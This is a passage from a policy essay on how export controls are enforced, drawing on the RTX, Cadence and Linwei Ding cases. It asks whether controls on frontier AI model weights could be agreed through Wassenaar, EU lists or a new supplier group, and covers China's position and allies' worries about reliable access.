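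RTX, another aerospace and defence company, disclosed 750 violations. Most involved what the State Department called "historical" issues at a firm that RTX had bought in 2018, according to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024). Some arose because staff had misjudged which rules applied to an item. In another case, Breaking Defense reported, an employee repeatedly visited Lebanon, and an internal investigation later found data on three types of missile on the employee's laptop. Customs officers rarely read the files on laptops that cross a border.

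The settlements average about $256,000 per violation for Boeing and $267,000 for RTX. These are modest sums for companies with annual revenues of tens of billions of dollars, and RTX can spend half of its penalty on improving its own compliance. But a settlement can also bring years of outside scrutiny, and the 3D Systems agreements included export bans. A company that depends on foreign sales and government contracts probably fears these measures more than the fine.

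Enforcement is slow, too. The violations at 3D Systems began in 2012, and the company settled in 2023. Downloads of Boeing's data in China began in 2013, and Boeing settled in 2024. Old data about military aircraft may still be worth protecting because the aircraft stay in service for decades, but an AI model can be out of date within a year, long before any penalty for exporting it.

### People who knew what they were doing

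Cadence, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the US government put a Cadence customer, China's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List for using American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told colleagues the same day that further sales to the university would need a licence.

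The sales continued under another name. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, employees of the Chinese subsidiary hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff while earning commission on the sales. University personnel downloaded software and chip designs from Cadence's own portals. Prosecutors counted at least 59 exports by September 2020, when Cadence ended the relationship. Cadence then let another Chinese company closely linked to the university take over the contracts.

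The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values the exports at $45.3 million. In total, Cadence agreed to pay $140.6 million in penalties and forfeiture, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if

chance of paying × penalty > gain from the sale.

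To be deterred, Cadence would have needed to expect at least a 32% chance of paying such a penalty if the whole $45.3 million was profit, or 16% if half of it was. Both figures seem high for transfers that are so hard to detect. The calculation also assumes that one person weighs the gain against the risk, but at Cadence the sales staff collected the commission and the company paid the penalty.

The people responsible for compliance can themselves violate export controls. Soong managed software licences for an American space research association, and his job included screening customers. He sold flight-test software through an intermediary to a Chinese university that he knew was on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024) reports that a trade compliance specialist at Boeing fabricated an export licence.

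Prison may deter individuals more than fines deter companies. Noshir Gowadia, an American engineer who gave China technical help with cruise missiles, was sentenced to 32 years in prison in 2011. But penalties rarely reach the foreign government that receives the technology. The university that bought Cadence's tools was not a party to the settlement and presumably kept what it had downloaded. Bigger fines would make companies more careful about whom they supply but would do little to discourage a state willing to use front companies or steal.

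### Proving that knowledge was controlled

Even when officials know about a transfer, they may struggle to show that it needed a licence. Norway expelled Karimi, who taught at the University of Agder, in January 2015. The authorities said he had passed on knowledge that Chinese researchers could use to develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Norway also expelled a Chinese doctoral student he had supervised, who later turned out to have links to a Chinese military missile research centre. The student had disclosed their joint research in his application for a Norwegian residence permit.

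A court in Oslo overturned the expulsions that September because it considered the work basic scientific research. The government won its appeal in Karimi's case. The appeal court found that the research was applied, because it had a specific military use, and that doctoral work draws on expertise beyond what is in the public domain. It treated the collaboration itself as the transfer, rather than the two men's published articles.

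A control on weights would avoid much of this argument, because investigators can compare two files more easily than they can reconstruct what a professor taught a student. But they would face the same difficulty if a developer's employee explained unpublished training methods to a foreign laboratory.

### Action without a prosecution

Licensing authorities can put pressure on a company without proving that it broke the law. Italy had given Hacking Team, which sold intrusion software, a general licence covering many destinations for several years. In July 2015 journalists reported on the company's internal emails about repressive customers. According to Bromley and Maletta, the press reported in April 2016 that Italy had suspended the licence, so Hacking Team had to apply separately for each export.

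Germany reportedly went further with Gamma International, the company behind the FinFisher spyware, by requiring an individual licence for every transfer and a certificate that the customer would not infect devices in Germany. Gamma's parent group later reportedly moved its work on intrusion software to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta caution that, without public data on licences, it is hard to tell how much differences in national rules contributed to such decisions.

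A developer of frontier models could not relocate to another country as easily as a spyware company, because it needs tens of thousands of chips for training. But it could send copies of its existing weights abroad before a new rule took effect, so a government would have to introduce the rule with little notice.

In urgent cases, the United States can act faster by barring companies from exporting without waiting for a trial. In 2022 it temporarily barred three American companies to prevent an "imminent violation", after they had sent China drawings for printing prototypes of satellite and rocket parts. The 2026 letter to Anthropic also took effect without a court case, but it imposed a new licence requirement on a company that nobody had accused of breaking export law.

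### Why the Google case was about theft

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for China's benefit. The jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors alleged that he secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies while still at Google.

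Prosecutors first charged the former Google worker in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. They later added espionage charges and identified seven categories of secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. None of the counts was for breaking export law.

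Theft law suited the case because prosecutors did not need to show that Google's documents were on a control list or that a particular file had left the country. The table compares theft law and export control law in broad terms.

| | Trade secret theft | Breach of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to prove | The defendant knowingly took a valuable secret without permission | The exporter sent or released a controlled item without a required licence |
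| Is a control-list entry needed? | No | Usually, unless a catch-all or a letter to the company applies |
| Must the secret reach a foreign country or person? | No | Yes |
| What if the owner agrees to the transfer? | There is no theft | The owner still needs a licence |
| Does it protect published weights? | No | Normally not |

Economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant meant, or knew, that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

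The fourth row is the main reason to have an export control as well as theft law, because theft law does not apply when a developer sells its own weights to a foreign ministry. An export control adds little against an employee who copies the weights in secret, as Khan did with centrifuge designs. A thief who sends the file abroad may break both laws, but a second charge is unlikely to deter someone already risking decades in prison.

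Both kinds of law depend on catching the offender. The FBI could arrest Ding because he lived in California, but a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service usually stays in that country, where the FBI cannot arrest them.

### Would weights be easier to police?

Controls on model weights would be easier to enforce in several ways. Thousands of companies handle controlled drawings, but only a few developers hold the weights of the most advanced models. Britain already inspects companies that have open licences, which cover many exports at once, and a government could visit every frontier developer several times a year. If a control-list entry named weights and set a clear threshold, developers would also be less likely to make the classification mistakes that RTX made, though a threshold based on capability tests would bring back some uncertainty about classification.

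The size of the file also helps enforcement. An engineer can attach a drawing to an email by mistake, but a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 500 gigabytes, which is too large to email by accident. A developer could also limit how fast data leaves each server. Lowering the limit from 10 gigabits per second to 10 megabits per second would increase the time needed to copy the file from about seven minutes to more than four and a half days, giving security staff time to notice. The slower connection could still carry over 1,000 ordinary text answers every second.

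Developers can log every attempt to open or copy the weights. Italian law has required similar tracking for controlled technology in the cloud since 2017. Exporters must use secure, trackable access procedures and systems that report access. But logs are useful only if someone reads them and the names in them are genuine. At Cadence, the downloads went through the company's own portals, and the customer was using an alias.

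Weights are harder to control in one respect, because a mistake leaves little time to respond. A company that discloses the leak of a missile drawing two years later may still do some good, but a leaked model could be in use in many places before the developer finishes its internal investigation.

Current practice encourages companies to disclose violations but gives them little reason to do so quickly. American officials gave RTX credit for disclosing its violations, while Cadence, which did not disclose voluntarily and cooperated only in part, received a 20% reduction from the maximum criminal fine. For weights, a government could require developers to report a suspected leak within a day or two, before they know how it happened, and reserve the most lenient treatment for those that meet the deadline. The report would warn hospitals, banks and software companies that they might be attacked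 using the stolen model, though it would not recover the file.

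## Could the regimes agree on an entry for weights?

A common entry for weights would commit every member of a regime to require export licenses for the same files, so a developer could not avoid one member's rule by exporting from another. Wassenaar is the natural place for such an entry, because the other two regimes cover only nuclear and missile items. But a Wassenaar entry needs the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, and would not bind China.

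### How an item gets onto a list

A member government drafts an entry and submits it to the other members. Their specialists examine the text in Wassenaar's Experts Group, where they can narrow it, change the threshold or postpone it for a year. If nobody objects, the entry goes to the plenary, an annual meeting of all members usually held in December, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Each government then has to change its own law.

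That last step alone can take more than a year. The EU list of November 2025 incorporated a Wassenaar list from December 2024, a nuclear suppliers' list from July 2024 and a missile Annex from March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. The delays were about 11, 16 and 20 months. Some of this time goes to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, which each have two months to object to a new list. Either can extend the period by another two months, as the National Law Review explains.

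These delays are long compared with the lead of closed-weight models over open-weight ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute found to be only four to seven months on cyber tests. If an entry set a fixed capability threshold that only the best closed models had reached, anyone might be able to download an equivalent model before the entry became law in Europe. A threshold that adjusts automatically, such as "more capable than the best published model", would be less affected by the delay.

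### What Russia's veto has stopped

Wassenaar had already lost time to the pandemic. Its plenary in late 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). By then Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both countries are members.

*EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin, claims that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since the invasion. The memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) is more cautious, and attributes the small number of changes that the regimes made in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Commission's version seems more accurate, because a few minor additions did get through, including the extension of an entry on metal powders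 to those made by ultrasonic atomisation.

Russia has a direct reason to object to new entries. EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, which normally follows the regimes' lists. Any item that Wassenaar adds is therefore likely to become one that European companies can't sell to Russia.

The members did agree on an updated list in December 2025, but many of the changes relaxed controls. The National Law Review reports that the general power threshold for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. The threshold for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The Wassenaar Arrangement also removed underwater vision and light systems, which it no longer considers militarily significant. Its next plenary was due in December 2026.

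A proposal on weights would also require a government to share sensitive information with Russian officials. To justify a threshold based on hacking ability, for example, it would have to explain which skills worry it and how it tests for them.

Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential, so a government could have proposed an entry for AI models without the public knowing. The EU's 2025 changes include no such entry, and the 2026 additions that the National Law Review describes mainly concern chips and the equipment for making them. The United States has the most experience drafting a control on weights, but it never enforced its own entry and formally removed it in November 2026. It would therefore struggle to persuade others to adopt one.

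### Smaller changes that might pass

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can apparently still agree on changes, although the United States, Russia and China are all members. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* names the group among those whose 2025 decisions the EU incorporated into its controls in 2026. The article does not mention the Missile Technology Control Regime, which suggests that the regime's list changed little or not at all in 2025.

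Governments could start by clarifying a definition, which is easier than agreeing on a new entry. In 2025 the EU added "algorithms", a word already used in the MTCR Annex, to its examples of technical data. Adding "trained model parameters" in the same way would clarify that a model fine-tuned on secret centrifuge drawings can count as technical data. This change would need no threshold and would not affect general models. MTCR partners might be receptive, since they described intangible transfers as a source of "serious risks and challenges" in their 35th-anniversary message.

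Some narrow biological models might fit better in a fourth regime, the Australia Group, which coordinates controls related to chemical and biological weapons. Its members are 42 countries and the EU, but not Russia or China (Australia Group, 2026). It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA by lowering the threshold from continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases to more than 500. This is some evidence that a regime without Russia can extend its controls, although DNA machines are much easier to define than dangerous models.

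### How quantum computers got onto the EU list

Several governments responded to the deadlock by introducing their own controls on emerging technologies. Akin lists the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK among those that did so in the two years before September 2025. The United States added controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking in September 2024, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. New Zealand introduced national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing in October 2025, according to the University of Liège (2025).

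The EU went further by adding items to its common list that Wassenaar had not agreed to control. Quantum computers are the clearest example.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The European Commission proposes a way to list items blocked at Wassenaar |
| 23 May 2025 | EU governments inform the Commission that they have all accepted extra commitments |
| 8 September 2025 | The Commission adopts a new list that includes quantum computers |
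| 15 November 2025 | The list takes effect |
| 20 November 2026 | A revised list drops know-how for quantum computers from the general technology entry for computers |

The process took 22 months from the Commission's proposal, but less than six months from the governments' commitment. The EU also revised the control a year later without needing Russia's agreement.

The legal basis looks a little strained. EU law lets the European Commission update the EU's control list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or under treaties. The Commission relied on commitments that governments had made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", but Wassenaar had not yet added them to its own list, and one EU country, Cyprus, is not a member.

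EU governments used the same method again in April 2026, and the resulting controls took effect seven months later. They extended the control on AI chips to less powerful chips designed for data centres, if their performance score per square millimetre of circuitry exceeds 5.92. A chip with a score of 3,000 is below the original threshold of 6,000, but if its circuits cover 500 square millimetres, its density is 6 and it is now controlled. If they cover 600 square millimetres, its density is 5 and it remains uncontrolled. An entry for weights could combine a compute threshold with a capability test in the same way.

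### Is this already a new supplier group?

These countries have begun to share a list in practice. Norway is outside the EU but bases its own list on the EU's, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that it will copy the latest additions. EU exporters can send many listed items to Norway and eight other countries, including the United States, Japan and the UK, under a standing authorisation instead of individual licences.

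Any EU member state can require a licence for items on another member state's national control list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. If France listed the weights of certain models, Germany could therefore require licences for them without writing its own entry. The Commission published a compilation of these national lists in July 2026.

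But the nuclear and missile regimes have licensing guidelines and a duty to consult over refusals, as well as shared control lists. The countries with matching controls on quantum computers and chips have no comparable arrangement of their own. Akin warns that separate national measures could create a patchwork of controls even within the EU's single market.

The EU could probably adopt an entry for weights within a year if all its governments wanted one. The entry would cover European models and copies of American models stored in European data centres. It would not affect weights that a developer sent from California to Brazil, so it would achieve little unless the United States adopted a similar control.

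### China's own list

China would be the largest gap in any entry agreed among Wassenaar members, because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models and, of the three regimes, it belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country can copy Wassenaar's control lists without joining. Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, calls the lists a public good in *General Debate Statement* and says that Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. But China has little reason to adopt an entry that would mainly protect the American lead in closed-weight models and might restrict Chinese companies.

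China does control some AI exports for its own purposes. It keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the items that require a licence. This gave Beijing a say over whether a buyer could get TikTok's algorithm. When the two governments reached an outline agreement on TikTok in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm.

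China can therefore use the catalogue to legally block the private sale of a valuable model, but the catalogue did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. China's use of the catalogue in the TikTok dispute looks more like economic bargaining than an effort to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, so it gives little basis for agreeing on a joint control.

Admitting China to a new group would bring in the other main supplier, but if the group decided by consensus, China could block changes as Russia does at Wassenaar. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but a customer who was refused an American model could download a Chinese one. Exclusion is therefore more reasonable if the control covers only models that are clearly ahead of any that Chinese companies have published.

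### A supplier group for frontier AI

The nuclear regime has inspired at least one detailed proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international AI agency that would monitor countries' rules for frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first register every such chip under a unique number, then track the chips with random audits and add security features to the hardware. They would tie imports to the agency's findings only later.

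Belfield argues that this could be easier to police than nuclear trade. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The incentive is also strong, since no country can train a frontier model without a large supply of chips.

The proposal is better suited to controlling training than copying. A country that lost access to new chips could still run a stolen model on a few servers it already had. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found significantly more efficient methods. He wrote in September 2024, before President Trump revoked the executive order that required frontier developers to report to the government.

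Without China, an export control group for weights would consist of one major supplier, the United States, and countries that mostly buy from it or host its data centres. The National Law Review reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier development. In 2025 American organisations released 59 notable models and Chinese ones 35, while no other country released more than eight.

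The buyers would still have something to offer. They could protect the weights stored on their territory and stop anyone from re-exporting them, and some make equipment that American chip companies need. In return, they would want reliable access to the best models.

### Why allies might hesitate

The June 2026 order to Anthropic made that access look much less reliable. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that the producing country can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

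President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the problem at that month's G7 summit, over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them would be harmed. The National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions even after the Commerce Department lifted the order.

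Allies could react by building their own models, but few can do so independently. According to the National Law Review, more than a third of national AI projects that start from an open model use an American one. Singapore's main model and one from the United Arab Emirates are based on Alibaba's Qwen. These countries would benefit from a group that guaranteed them access, though Chinese open-weight models give them an alternative that nobody can switch off.

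Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate access guarantees and pool their resources regionally. In a supplier group, such a guarantee might require the United States to consult members before cutting off their access, and to keep a model running for their hospitals and power grids during a dispute. A voluntary group like Wassenaar could not enforce the guarantee, because each member makes its own licensing decisions. Allies would probably need a binding agreement with the United States, and the United States would have to give up some of the freedom it used in June.
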